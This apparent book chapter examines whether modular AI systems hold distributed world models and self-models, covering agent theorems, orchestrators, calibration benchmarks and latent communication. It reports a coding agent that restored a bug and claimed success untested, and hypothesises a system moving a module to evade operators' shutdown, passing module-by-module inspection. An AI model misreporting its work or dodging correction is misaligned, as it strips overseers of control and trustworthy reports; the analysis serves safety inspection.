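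Richens and colleagues built each agent to learn an explicit model from its training record and to consult that model when choosing actions. The recovery procedure had access only to the choices, so the experiment tests the procedure well. It doesn't show that agents without a built-in model develop one. The claim that other kinds of agents must also contain the information rests on the proof.

### From one agent to an assembled system

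The proof uses only the policy and makes no assumption about what computes it. Richens and colleagues discuss single agents, so extending the result to systems of modules is an inference, though a small one. A dispatch system with an orchestrator, two switch readers and a log also maps a history and a goal to an action. If the whole system meets the theorem's conditions, its policy determines a model of its environment, even if an inspector has examined every module and found none.

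The full-observation condition also applies to the whole system. If the two switch modules together observe everything relevant, the theorem could apply to the assembled system without applying to either module.

This way of finding a model also avoids the problem of the clock and the list, in which the function that reads the state supplies all the information. The procedure is the same for every agent and environment. It needs the names of the states and actions but not how they are connected, so what it recovers must come from the policy. However, the procedure runs the whole system again for each question, so it is not a simple function of the joint state, and the theorem does not guarantee that a simple probe would find the model there.

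The environment a system is good at steering determines what its model must cover. Skill at routing vehicles implies a model of roads, but not of people. But suppose the environment includes a supervisor who approves or rejects plans, and the system can reliably obtain many different sequences of approvals and rejections. If the supervisor's responses are regular enough to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the system must contain a model of how the supervisor responds to its actions. Engineers therefore cannot consistently claim that such a system is good at steering people's responses in general but has no model of those responses.

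The theorem's assumption that every state can be reached from every other limits a similar argument for self-models. Permanent shutdown violates this assumption because the system can do nothing afterwards to return to an earlier state. The theorem may apply to a pause that operators routinely reverse, but it does not directly prove that a capable system must know what would cause it to be shut down permanently.

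Competence at many goals also requires less causal knowledge than competence in many environments. Suppose a warning lamp and a barrier at the bridge always change in the same step. Either the lamp's circuit moves the barrier or the barrier's circuit switches the lamp, and the probabilities are the same in both cases. A dispatch system could achieve every goal as well as possible without knowing which, until an electrician disconnected the lamp. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

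### Short-sighted modules in a far-sighted system

If long chains of goals force a system to contain a model, designers might try to avoid one by giving each module only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues show why this works for a single agent in a further theorem. When an agent always chooses the best action for reaching a given set of states at the next step, its policy places no limit on any of the transition probabilities.

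Their proof constructs an environment in which every action has the same effect. Every choice is then equally good, so any list of best actions is correct, and each probability can take any value from 0 to 1. An investigator who has only the list cannot rule out any of these values. The list may still show how actions compare. If it recommends the bridge for reaching the north bank, the bridge is at least as likely to work as the longer road, but the list cannot show whether the bridge works 90 per cent of the time or 9 per cent.

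This result applies to the policy of one agent and doesn't extend to a system made of such agents. In the dispatch example, suppose a driving module takes the name of the next junction and picks the action most likely to reach it. A counter at the depot records how many vehicles have left by the longer road, and a counter on the north bank records how many of them have arrived. The driving module needs no probabilities. Neither counter alone gives the success rate, since 70 arrivals could come from 70 departures or from 7,000.

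Suppose the counters show 100 departures and 70 arrivals, and the orchestrator receives the either-or goal with ten attempts. One line of code can choose well by multiplying arrivals by ten and departures by k, then choosing "at most k" if the second product is at least as large as the first. With these counts, the choice changes at k = 7, as it would for a perfect agent. The orchestrator then passes the driving module one junction at a time.

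In this system, the probability of getting through is a distributed model, and the orchestrator's line of code is the combiner. Adding a pair of counters for every road would give the system a model of the whole network. Each module would still plan only a short way ahead, so an inspector who checked only that would have no reason to object.

### Limits of the inference

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A system might have a vast table listing the right first action for every goal. An investigator could extract the transition probabilities from that table, although the system never calculates with them. Under Li and colleagues' definition, such a table would probably not count as a model, just as a table of move sequences is not a model of tic-tac-toe. The difference matters if someone later gives the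 system a goal that isn't in the table, because a system that could plan with the probabilities could handle it.

The theorem also doesn't show where in the system the information is. It could be in one overlooked module, in the orchestrator's rules, or spread over a dozen stores. To find it, investigators have to change parts of the system and see how its choices change.

Memory causes a further difficulty. The paper doesn't discuss it, but it follows from the definition of a policy. The extraction procedure assumes that each answer depends only on the goal and the history. If the system keeps notes between questions, its fifth answer may also depend on the first four. The investigator must either restore the memory to the same state before each question or count the earlier questions as part of the history. In a modular system, this applies to every log, cache and database that can affect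 an action, including those outside the modules under inspection.

Although competence can support the inference that a system has a model, poor performance is not good evidence that it lacks one. An agent with an accurate model can still perform badly because it plans badly, and questioning its policy may then fail to recover what a probe of its internal state would find. For example, a system whose modules contain excellent information about its operators might fail every test of competence because of a bug in the orchestrator.

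### Systems that see only part of their world

Few real systems see the full state of their environment. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav, 2026) extends the result to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), environments whose state the agent sees only in part. Goyal and Yadav assume that the environment regularly returns to a starting point, so an investigator can recreate the same history of observations and question the agent again. Under this assumption, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its future observations.

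Recreating a history exactly can take an enormous number of attempts. Goyal and Yadav show that the investigator can instead accept any history that leaves nearly the same beliefs about the hidden state. This adds a small, bounded error and reduces the number of samples exponentially.

Cifuentes's proof doesn't need resets. Its goals refer to the true states of the environment, even if the agent cannot see them. A blind agent can satisfy the either-or goals by choosing an alternative at the start and then acting at random, because it will eventually make the required attempts by accident. Only the initial choice requires information about the probabilities. The proof works only if there is no deadline, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay could make the result false.

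Cifuentes also allows the agent to choose at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. The argument fails at one half because an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives and always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, so its choices would reveal nothing about its model.

An agent whose goals refer only to what it observes need not have a model of the underlying world. This matters for systems that engineers train or judge by their records. A dispatch system whose goals are about entries in the delivery log needs to predict what the log will show. It needs a model of the vehicles only to the extent that the entries depend on them. If a clerk sometimes marks late deliveries as on time, the system also needs information about the clerk to predict the log.

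*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) considers agents that bet on the results of actions. It shows that an agent whose average loss is low compared with that of the best bets must store two histories differently in its memory if they call for clearly different bets. An agent that stored them identically would have to bet the same way in both cases and would often lose.

The bet requires only that the histories produce different joint states, so the result doesn't depend on a single module distinguishing them. If the dispatch system stores the two switch positions separately, two histories can leave the north store the same and still produce different joint states.

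### The case against inferring a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. On this view, a machine doesn't need an internal map because it can look at its surroundings whenever it has to act, and intelligent behaviour can arise from repeated sensing and acting. Brooks's robots consisted of layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, with no central model to coordinate them.

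Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot become generally competent by looking at the world instead of modelling it. An agent can look to see whether the road is clear now, but not how many of the next ten vehicles will get through. The either-or goals force the agent to commit before it has made any attempts. Brooks's position is much stronger for tasks that a machine can easily retry. A robot that bumps into a chair can turn and try again, so it may clean a room well without estimating where the chairs are. Many useful modular systems do tasks like this. The argument from modules is most likely to hold for them, and it becomes less convincing as a system becomes good at a wider range of distant goals.

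An older theorem appears to rule out even that possibility. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator is anything that keeps a system within desired limits, as a thermostat does for a room. If the title were right, any competent controller, however narrow its task, would contain a model.

According to Richens and colleagues, the proof of the good regulator theorem establishes only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. A regulator that does the same thing in every state meets this description, and it would be strange to call that a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complex.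 They also point to simulated creatures that carry out tasks with no apparent model.

Virgo and colleagues prove a broader theorem by changing what counts as a model. They call a regulator good if there is some set of acceptable situations that it and its environment never leave once inside. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the regulator as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs change consistently as the regulator receives input. Every good regulator has a model in this sense, including one that regulates only itself.

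This generality means that the model can be trivial. For example, a heater with no sensor might always run at the same power, in a room that loses heat at just the right rate to stay between 19 and 25 degrees. An observer can attribute to the heater a true, unchanging belief that the temperature is in that range. Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the observer imposes the model and that another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same heater.

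A test for world models that every working thermostat passes is of little use to a safety inspector. Most individual modules would pass it, as would the assembled system, so it could not distinguish a safe design from a dangerous one. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is more useful because it requires broad competence and lets an investigator recover specific probabilities and compare them with the real environment.

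Experiments on route prediction show how easily an evaluator can overestimate competence. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. The networks almost always produced legal turns and usually produced valid routes between start and end points that had not been paired in training.

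Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the routes fitted a single street map. Two routes that end at the same junction, with the same destination ahead, should allow the same continuations, while routes that end at different junctions should differ in at least one. The networks often failed these tests. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes contained impossible streets, some of which passed over others. When the researchers forced the networks to take detours, performance fell sharply.

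These results are compatible with the theorem. Proposing a legal turn is a next-step task, which a system can do perfectly without having any of the transition probabilities. Finding routes requires more, but good results on ordinary journeys don't show that the failure rate is low for every goal of a given depth. The detours revealed goals on which the networks did much worse.

A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa and colleagues, 2025), reported a similar gap in physics. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, but its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that best fitted them differed between samples of solar systems.

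An evaluator who wants to infer a model from an assembled system's competence should therefore test the system on unfamiliar goals and after forcing it off its usual course. A system that fails these tests could still do harm. The taxi networks reached most ordinary destinations with a map that no city could have, and a system with an equally incoherent model of its operators could influence them in familiar situations.

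## The orchestrator and the system's model of itself

Tests of competence can show that an assembled system has information about its surroundings, but not where that information is. The orchestrator is a sensible place to look first because it usually receives the modules' results. It also has to choose between modules, and choosing well requires information about what each can do. If a system has a self-model that nobody deliberately built, the orchestrator is the part most likely to contain or assemble it.

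### One cycle of orchestration

Suppose a clinic across the river asks the dispatch system to deliver a box of medicine by five o'clock. The orchestrator first has to turn the request into a condition it can check later, so it needs some representation of the destination and the deadline.

The orchestrator then chooses a module. To call the north switch reader instead of the customer database, it must represent, at least as an entry in a list, a fact about the world (the switches affect the route) and a fact about the system's own parts (this module reports on one of those switches).

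Next, the orchestrator writes the module's input. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator creates a helper for each subtask by choosing four things: the instruction, the context to pass on, the tools the helper may use and the language model that runs it. Each choice depends on what the orchestrator expects of the helper. Leaving out the deadline, for example, makes sense only if the helper can do its job without it.

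The orchestrator has to interpret each result that comes back. A report of "up" is useless unless something in the system represents which switch it refers to and how old the report is. The orchestrator then updates its record, so that the north report is still available when the south report arrives. In *ODSA* (2026), the orchestrator is the only part with a memory. The workers are fresh calls to the same language model, and each receives only the problem and the action it has to carry out. Examining the workers one by one would therefore reveal nothing about how the investigation as a whole was going.

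Finally, the orchestrator decides whether to stop. It has to compare the record with the task and estimate whether another attempt would help, which depends on what its modules can still achieve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score), found no method that explicitly trained the decision to stop.

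### Fixed code

Programmers can write the whole cycle by hand. One rule in the dispatch system might choose the bridge if the switch reports match and the longer road if they don't. Another might try a failed reader three times before choosing the longer road. The first rule contains the designers' model of the bridge, and the limit of three attempts contains their model of the readers. If a reader fails 30 per cent of the time and its failures are independent, all three attempts fail only 2.7 per cent of the time. If a flood has cut the cable, trying again is pointless, but the code has no way to represent that.

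An inspector can read these rules before the system runs, and they change only when a programmer edits them. An audit that covers the readers, the log and the route planner will miss these rules if it assumes the orchestrator only connects those parts. The effect of sending a vehicle over the bridge is written in one branch of the program, where a very simple procedure can find it.

### A written record of facts and progress

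A language model can replace the hand-written rules and keep notes as it works. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system of this kind. Its orchestrator directs modules that browse the web, read files and write code, along with a terminal that runs the code and contains no language model.

The orchestrator keeps two records. The *task ledger* lists facts that the user supplied or the system has verified, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses. After filling it in, the orchestrator uses written descriptions of the modules to draw up a plan. At every turn it also fills in a *progress ledger* by answering five questions:

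- Is the task complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which module should act next?
- What instruction should that module get?

A counter goes up whenever the team repeats itself or makes no progress. Once the count exceeds two, the orchestrator considers what went wrong, revises the task ledger and the plan, and has the modules clear their memories. The ledger is then the main remaining record of what the team has learned.

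Together, the ledgers contain a plain-English model of the relevant part of the world and another of the system's own parts and progress. Fourney and colleagues tested the ledgers' value by replacing the orchestrator with a simpler one that only picked the next module. On GAIA, a set of questions that often require browsing, reading files and calculating, performance fell by 31 per cent. The simpler orchestrator also lacked planning, loop detection and explicit instructions, so the drop cannot be attributed to the loss of the ledgers alone.

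Removing individual modules revealed abilities that no description listed. Without the programmer and the terminal, the team had the file reader go through a program and predict its output. Without the file reader, the team looked for an online PDF viewer. Anyone relying on the written capability list would have underestimated what the system could do. However, a team without language models probably could not have made these substitutions.

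Later designs show that such a record can be simple. The ledger in *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, has four fields for each task: an identifier, a description, the module responsible and the status. Automated tools check that every pending task has an owner. The ledger stores the state of the whole project outside the individual language models' conversations, where long contexts make it unreliable. In the coding system *GVS5H* (2026), a manager coordinates the work through a shared store, using a fixed prompt and no training in coordination.

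### The Conductor

A coordinator can also learn from the results of its choices which module to use. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to direct much larger ones. Its seven workers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, and four options based on smaller open models.

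The Conductor delegates questions to workers by writing a plan of up to five steps. Each step contains an instruction, the number of the worker that will carry it out and a list of the earlier answers that worker may see. In one example, the Conductor tells worker 2 to devise an algorithm for a programming problem, then worker 0 to turn it into Python.

The training signal was very sparse. A plan earned 0 if a program could not parse it, 0.5 if it ran but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to the right one. For each problem, the Conductor produced a group of plans, and training made the plans that scored above the group's average more likely. Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor for 200 rounds on 960 problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. The score contained no description of the workers, so during training the Conductor could learn about them only from which plans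 succeeded.

Across seven benchmarks, the Conductor's system averaged 77.27 per cent, compared with 74.78 for GPT-5, the best single worker. On GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, it scored 87.5, against 84.8 for the best worker, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The advantage was larger in a more constrained comparison on three benchmarks outside the training set, where the system averaged 61.93 and the best worker 52.34. Several calls to strong models cost more than one call, but the Conductor's plans averaged only three steps. In a separate comparison, they also beat each worker working alone with up to five chances to revise its answer.

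As training went on, the Conductor began to assign planning and checking to separate steps. It usually used one or two steps for multiple-choice questions that mainly test factual knowledge, and three or four for hard programming problems. It also came to choose mostly the three strongest workers, using the open models only in very specific cases.

A smaller Conductor with 3 billion parameters settled on the same distribution of workers but scored lower on programming problems. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better instructions. Learning which workers are strong was apparently easier than learning to write good instructions for them, and a very small module could do it.

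### Coordinators since the Conductor

Sakana AI, the company behind the Conductor, also developed the coordinator described in *Trinity*. The company used evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a program and keeps the versions that score best. On average, the coordinated system outperformed every model in its pool on four kinds of task it had not trained on. Sakana AI then built both lines of research into a commercial product.

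Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) explains how the faster version of that product chooses a worker. A language model reads the request, and a small added network, the selection head, turns the model's internal state into one score per worker. The system sends the request to a worker without the coordinator writing a word. For the first stage of training, Sakana AI ran every worker several times on each of a large set of questions and calculated its average result. If r̄ⱼ is the average for worker j, the head learned to match the probabilities

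p(j) = exp(r̄ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(r̄ₖ/τ),

where τ is a constant that sets how strongly the probabilities favour the best worker. In the second stage, evolutionary search adjusted the coordinator on whole coding sessions, with a score of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. These sessions revealed differences that test scores had hidden, since some models that reasoned well were unreliable when they had to edit files or use tools.

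*Training the Orchestrator* (2026) trains a coordinator on successful runs of a planning system with 21 modules, then combines the learned policy with hard-coded rules. The training treats every choice in a successful run as correct, including any that contributed nothing, so the coordinator may also learn to make useless choices. *E³-Orch* (2026) compares different decisions made after the same history, which gives better evidence of what each decision achieves. In *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026), a system of three small language models scored 61.1 per cent on a general-knowledge test after the first round of training the orchestrator and 82.7 per cent after the fifth. The best of the three models alone scored 78.2 per cent.

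### Self-model or table of habits

A coordinator could assign questions well using a lookup table that pairs each kind of question with a worker. By Li and colleagues' standard, such a table would probably not be a model of the workers. A self-model would require that a simple function could recover, from the coordinator's state, something like how well each worker would do on the question at hand.

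Fugu's coordinator comes close to meeting this standard by design. After the first stage of training, the selection head recovers the workers' relative strengths from the coordinator's internal state. If the head is small enough to count as a simple function, the coordinator contains a model of part of the system. The model also has a causal role, because the head's scores determine which worker gets the request.

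This self-model is narrow, however, because the head's scores show which workers are better than others but not whether any of them is good. Suppose two workers succeed on 90 and 70 per cent of attempts at one question, and on 30 and 10 per cent at another. The formula gives the same probabilities in both cases, since adding the same constant to every worker's average does not change them. Similarly, Richens and colleagues showed that an agent's best choices for the next step need not reveal the underlying probabilities. The rest of the coordinator's state may contain more information. The second stage of training could also weaken the link between scores and abilities, because it rewards completed tasks whether or not the scores remain accurate.

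The evidence that the Conductor models its workers' abilities is mixed. Nielsen and colleagues trained it further on randomly chosen subsets of workers so that it could handle restricted pools, which suggests that its original choices were partly habits suited to one fixed team. In another extension, the Conductor could call itself, see the result of its first plan and write a new one. On a programming benchmark where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, the second plans shifted work to Claude and Gemini. A coordinator that adjusted its estimate of each worker's ability would do this, but so would one that habitually tried a different worker after a poor answer.

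Engineers could better distinguish these explanations by switching which workers two of the numbers refer to, without telling the coordinator. A coordinator using a fixed table would keep sending the same questions to the same numbers, whereas one that tracked its workers' abilities would change its choices as results came in. The evidence so far shows at most that learned coordinators contain partial self-models covering the relative abilities of their workers. These experiments provide no evidence that the coordinators represent their operators or what would cause a shutdown.

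Sakana AI's product announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, adds that the coordinator can call copies of itself. The coordinator's own strengths and weaknesses then affect which worker it should choose, so training could favor a representation of them.

### Self-models assembled from ordinary files

A system can also have a self-model without any trained coordinator. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, count a record as part of an agent's world model if the agent can use it to choose, check or revise later actions. They describe the world models of current language-model agents as spread across prompts, weights, stores, tools and controller code. The self-model, one of the seven components they list, covers the agent's abilities, the limits of its knowledge and its uncertainty. They call its present state "fragmentary".

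The dispatch system might keep the fragments in four files:

- A configuration file places the south switch reader on server 4.
- A maintenance calendar has operators switching off server 4 at 02:00 on Sunday.
- A tool description lists both switch readers as necessary for choosing the bridge.
- An error log shows that the reader took six hours to return after each of the last two shutdowns.

None of these files contains the fact that the system will probably be unable to use the bridge until 08:00 on Sunday, but a program can work it out by looking up the reader's server, then the server's next shutdown, then the usual delay. The four files together therefore contain a distributed model of the system's own future abilities, and the combiner can be as simple as a short database query.

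The orchestrator might use this result to send Sunday's deliveries early, as its designers would want. But if it also had a reliability rule that moved any necessary module to another server before an expected failure, it would move the south reader before the operators switched off server 4. If they were switching off the server because the reader was misbehaving, the system would have evaded their correction, even though no module represented the operators' reasons or had a goal of surviving.

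The files may also be wrong or go unused. Upreti and colleagues describe a coding agent that corrects a faulty comparison in a program, then restores the fault with a second edit and reports success without rerunning the test. A record of the first edit would have helped only if something had compared it with the second edit.

They propose writing the self-model down as an explicit registry of capabilities and adding a monitor for the whole run. They find that most current designs lack this monitoring layer. Such a registry would break the rule that no module may contain a self-model, but inspectors could read it. If the same information were scattered across four files, it would pass a module-by-module inspection and be much harder to notice.

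### Predicting combined abilities

If the orchestrator is a language model, it has to judge how well the system will do when a task needs several abilities at once. The *MIRROR* benchmark (Wang, 2026) tested a simpler version of this problem by giving single language models tasks that combined two subjects, such as arithmetic and factual knowledge, and asking the models how likely they were to answer correctly.

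Wang measured how much worse the predictions became when subjects were combined. Suppose a model expects to succeed on 60 per cent of tasks in one subject but succeeds on only 50 per cent, an error of 0.1. On tasks that combine subjects, it expects to succeed on 80 per cent but succeeds on only 30 per cent, an error of 0.5. The *compositional calibration error* is the difference between the two errors, 0.4. A score of zero would mean that combining subjects made the predictions no worse.

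The first version of the test had about 25 tasks, and 15 models scored between 0.500 and 0.943. A larger version had 112 tasks covering every pair of eight subjects, and 16 models scored between 0.434 and 0.758. On the combined tasks, every model's average confidence was above 73 per cent, while accuracy was below 54 per cent.

Wang also tested whether the models would act more sensibly if they had better information about their own abilities. Each task had parts in different subjects, and the models could answer a part themselves or pass it on. The failure rate was the share of parts in a model's weak subjects that it attempted alone and got wrong. It averaged 60.0 per cent with no help and 60.5 per cent when the models received their own past scores. Adding an instruction to act on the scores reduced it to 51.4 per cent. When an external program used the scores to decide which parts the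 model could attempt, the rate fell to 14.3 per cent.

Some of that last fall comes from how Wang counts failures, because a part that the model passes on cannot count as a failure. The effect on the whole system is more informative. With a helper that was right about half the time, overall success rose from 37.3 to 47.5 per cent. The program also passed on more parts than it needed to, since 38.7 per cent of them were ones the model would not have failed.

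MIRROR did not test systems of many modules, and most of its models were open-weight ones well behind today's best, so it cannot show how well a current orchestrator would predict its team's performance. It does show that a system can use a self-model better than the language model inside it can. Putting the past scores in the model's prompt made no measurable difference, but a simple program that acted on the same scores changed what the system did.

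A program can also combine scores that a language model would combine badly. If one module succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the next 80 per cent, and their failures are independent, both succeed 72 per cent of the time. Without independence, the figure could be from 70 to 80 per cent, and the orchestrator would need a log of their joint results to narrow that range.

### When a causal model of the modules helps

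Even a long log can mislead an orchestrator, because whoever made the recorded choices usually had reasons for them. Suppose the longer road takes 40 minutes in good weather and 60 in a storm, and dispatchers have used it only in storms. The log shows an average of 60 minutes and doesn't record the weather. If one day in ten is stormy and the orchestrator starts using that road every day, the true average will be 42 minutes. More records of the dispatchers' choices would not correct this 18-minute error.

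In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) study this problem in systems whose modules affect one another. They prove, for a simple linear case, that a predictor fitted perfectly to past records can still make errors when the agent chooses its own actions, and that these errors can pass from module to module. In a simulation, the squared error of such a predictor rose from 0.043 to 16.309 as they strengthened a hidden common cause, while the error of a predictor that had the true causal links stayed at about 0.040.

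Causal Compose tries to discover the links between modules. Each module records its actions and the changes in its own state, then shares short summaries of events that might affect other modules. A program looks for cases where a change in one module repeatedly follows an action in another, with a consistent direction and delay. When the language model proposes an action, the system checks that the action's prerequisites hold, predicts its effects on other modules, and has the model revise it if there is a conflict. Afterwards, the system compares the prediction with what happened.

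Song and Cai also calculate how many trials this takes. Suppose there are E true links, each tested in at least N trials. In each trial, the action occurs with probability at least q, and the program detects the response with probability at least r. If the trials are independent, the probability of missing at least one link is at most E × exp(−Nqr). With ten links, q = 0.5 and r = 0.4, 35 trials per link reduce this to below 1 per cent. Coincidences could also produce false links, and the result doesn't limit how many.

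They tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and on retail and airline customer service. Success rates were as follows, in per cent:

| World model supplied to the agent | Household | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.79 | 38.10 | 18.19 |
| Fitted to recorded sequences | 37.31 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| True causal links | 42.54 | 52.38 | 23.81 |
| Causal Compose | 49.55 | 54.86 | 39.05 |

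The model fitted to recorded sequences did worse than no model in two of the three settings. The full method, which also uses the true links to check actions, did better in all three than providing the links alone. In another customer-service test, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45 to 75 per cent for an agent that already had the true links. Causal information helped most when the links determined which actions were valid and the agent received the links in a form it could use when choosing an action.

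These comparisons have no confidence intervals, and Song and Cai advise against reading such results as precise rankings. Several of the retail percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, which suggests a small sample. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size could easily change in a larger test.

The way Causal Compose obtains its links matters as much to the argument from modules as its gains do. Each module contributed only a partial record, and combining these records produced the map of how the modules affect one another. Song and Cai built one such map, 1.4 kilobytes in size, from 140 records for less than five US cents.

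## Messages passed between modules

In 1984, the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins began studying how US Navy crews find their ship's position near land. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats the navigation team as a single computing system made up of people, instruments and a chart. No observer on the team can see the ship's position, but the team works it out by passing short messages.

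One person can navigate a ship alone in open water, but the work near a port can require a team, which repeats the same cycle about every three minutes. Two observers, one on each side of the ship, together sight three landmarks and read off each one's bearing, its direction in degrees clockwise from north. They report the bearings by telephone to a recorder, who logs them and repeats them aloud. A plotter draws a line on the chart for each bearing, and the ship is where the lines cross.

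Suppose a chimney has a bearing of 000, due north. The ship must be on the line running south from the chimney. If a lighthouse has a bearing of 090, due east, the ship must also be on the line running west from the lighthouse, so it is where the two lines cross. The third bearing is a check on this position. A church 3 km east and 3 km north of the ship should have a bearing of 045, which gives a line through the same point. If the observer misreads it as 050, the three lines form a triangle about half a kilometre across, and the plotter can see that something is wrong.

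Seifert and Hutchins note in *Learning from Error* that a bearing may be only three digits on a scale to the observer. The plotter turns the digits back into a direction and combines it with the other bearings. The researchers saw a surprising number of errors aboard the ships, but the teams caught and corrected nearly all of them. Testing crew members individually would have given a poor idea of how reliable the final position was.

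Until the plotter draws the lines, the team has only a distributed model of the ship's position, and the plotter and chart are the combiner. But the modules here are people who know what ships and coastlines are. Novices usually start by taking readings and work their way up, so the plotter has often done every earlier job. The case therefore shows that a team can find a position that none of its members knew, but it doesn't show that parts with no model of the world can build one. Hutchins later called the book's account of how such abilities arise from people's interaction with their surroundings "profoundly incomplete".

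### What a receiver can learn from a message

The *data processing inequality*, a basic result in information theory, limits what messages can achieve. Let W be the state of the world, X the information the sender has, M the message, and Y whatever the receiver works out from it. If the receiver has no other source of information about W, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; M) ≤ I(W; X).

The receiver learns no more about the world than the message carries, and the message carries no more than the sender had. To prove the first part, split the information that M and Y together give about W in two ways:

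I(W; M) + I(W; Y given M) = I(W; Y) + I(W; M given Y).

The second term on the left is zero because Y depends on the world only through M. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(W; Y) cannot exceed I(W; M). This inequality is the exact form of Drexler's principle about components and information.

It is easy to misapply the inequality by overlooking what the receiver already has. In the dispatch system, the north switch report alone carries no information about the bridge, but a module that already has the south report learns a full bit from it:

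I(B; N given S) = 1.

The information in the message and the receiver's own store together limit what the receiver can work out. A message can therefore complete a world model without containing any part of it, and an inspector who checks messages one at a time will miss this.

The inequality also applies to faulty connections. If the line swaps "up" and "down" in one report out of ten, the receiver who has the south report gets only about 0.53 bits of information about the bridge. The receiver can't recover the rest by processing the report further, although a second report would help.

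As in the example of the two large primes, counting bits leaves out the computation that a message can save the receiver.

### How much a message could carry

A message's capacity, the largest number of bits it could carry, varies widely between formats. A *token* is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. As it reads, the model also stores internal numbers for each token, and engineers can send these to another model instead of text.

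| Message | Calculation | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | log₂ 2 | 1 |
| Bearing in whole degrees | log₂ 360 | about 8.5 |
| One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 | log₂ 128,000 | about 17 |
| Stored internal numbers for one token | 32 layers × 8 heads × 2 lists × 128 numbers × 16 bits | 1,048,576 |

The last row describes a typical medium-sized model. It agrees with measurements in *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Smieszek and Ge, 2026). The paper reports about 144 mebibytes of stored numbers for 1,023 tokens in a model with 4 billion parameters, or about 1.18 million bits per token.

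A message's capacity can exceed the information it contains, and the receiver may use even less. The model calculates its stored numbers from the text it has read. A second copy of the model could calculate the same numbers from the same text, so it can learn no more about the world from them than from the text, which carries at most 17 bits per token. Nearly all of the million bits are results of calculations the receiving copy could have done itself. A different model may learn more from the numbers, because they also depend on what the sender learned in training.

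### Passing internal numbers instead of text

A *latent message* consists of internal numbers that one neural network passes directly to another. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and sends it through a stack of layers. The list that comes out of a layer is the token's *hidden state* at that layer. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to score every token in its vocabulary and choose the next one.

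Each layer also stores two kinds of list for every token, called keys and values. When the model processes a later token, the layer compares it with the stored keys and draws on the values for the closest matches. This store, the *key-value cache*, saves the model from reprocessing the whole text for every new token.

When two models communicate in text, the sender reduces its hidden states to a series of tokens, and the receiver builds its own hidden states from them. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, leave out the text. Their system, LatentMAS, links copies of one language model. In one arrangement, the copies act as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

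1. The planner reads the question and its instructions, which fills its cache.
2. Instead of choosing a token, it feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input. A fixed matrix first converts the hidden state to the form that the input layer expects. The planner repeats this up to 80 times.
3. The critic receives the planner's cache for every layer, puts it in front of its own and continues in the same way.
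4. The refiner does the same, and then the solver writes the answer. Nothing before that answer is in words.

The method needs no training. On nine benchmarks, it was up to 14.6 per cent more accurate than the systems Zou and colleagues compared it with. It produced 70.8 to 83.7 per cent fewer tokens and ran at least four times as fast. The savings look more dependable than the gains in accuracy. When Liao and colleagues adapted the method to a newer kind of model, it produced 53 to 80 per cent fewer tokens than a text-based team, but its accuracy ranged from 4 points lower to 10 points higher. They used only 100 questions per benchmark, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

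A planner that writes a text message selects what to include, whereas a planner in LatentMAS passes on the cache for everything it has read, including its instructions. If its prompt contains a fact the critic is not supposed to have, the critic receives that fact in a usable form.

Deleting part of the cache may not solve this. In an experiment in *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025), a model read some worked examples and then a question, and the researchers deleted the part of the cache for the examples. Accuracy was 62.3 per cent, compared with 63.4 per cent when they kept that part and 58.4 per cent when the model had never seen the examples. Because the model had read the examples first, they had already changed the numbers stored for the question.

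The main system in that paper connects two different language models, a "Sharer" and a "Receiver", which both read the question. A small trained network converts the Sharer's cache into a form the Receiver can use and adds the result to the Receiver's own cache. A gate at each layer can block this addition. The two language models do not change during training.

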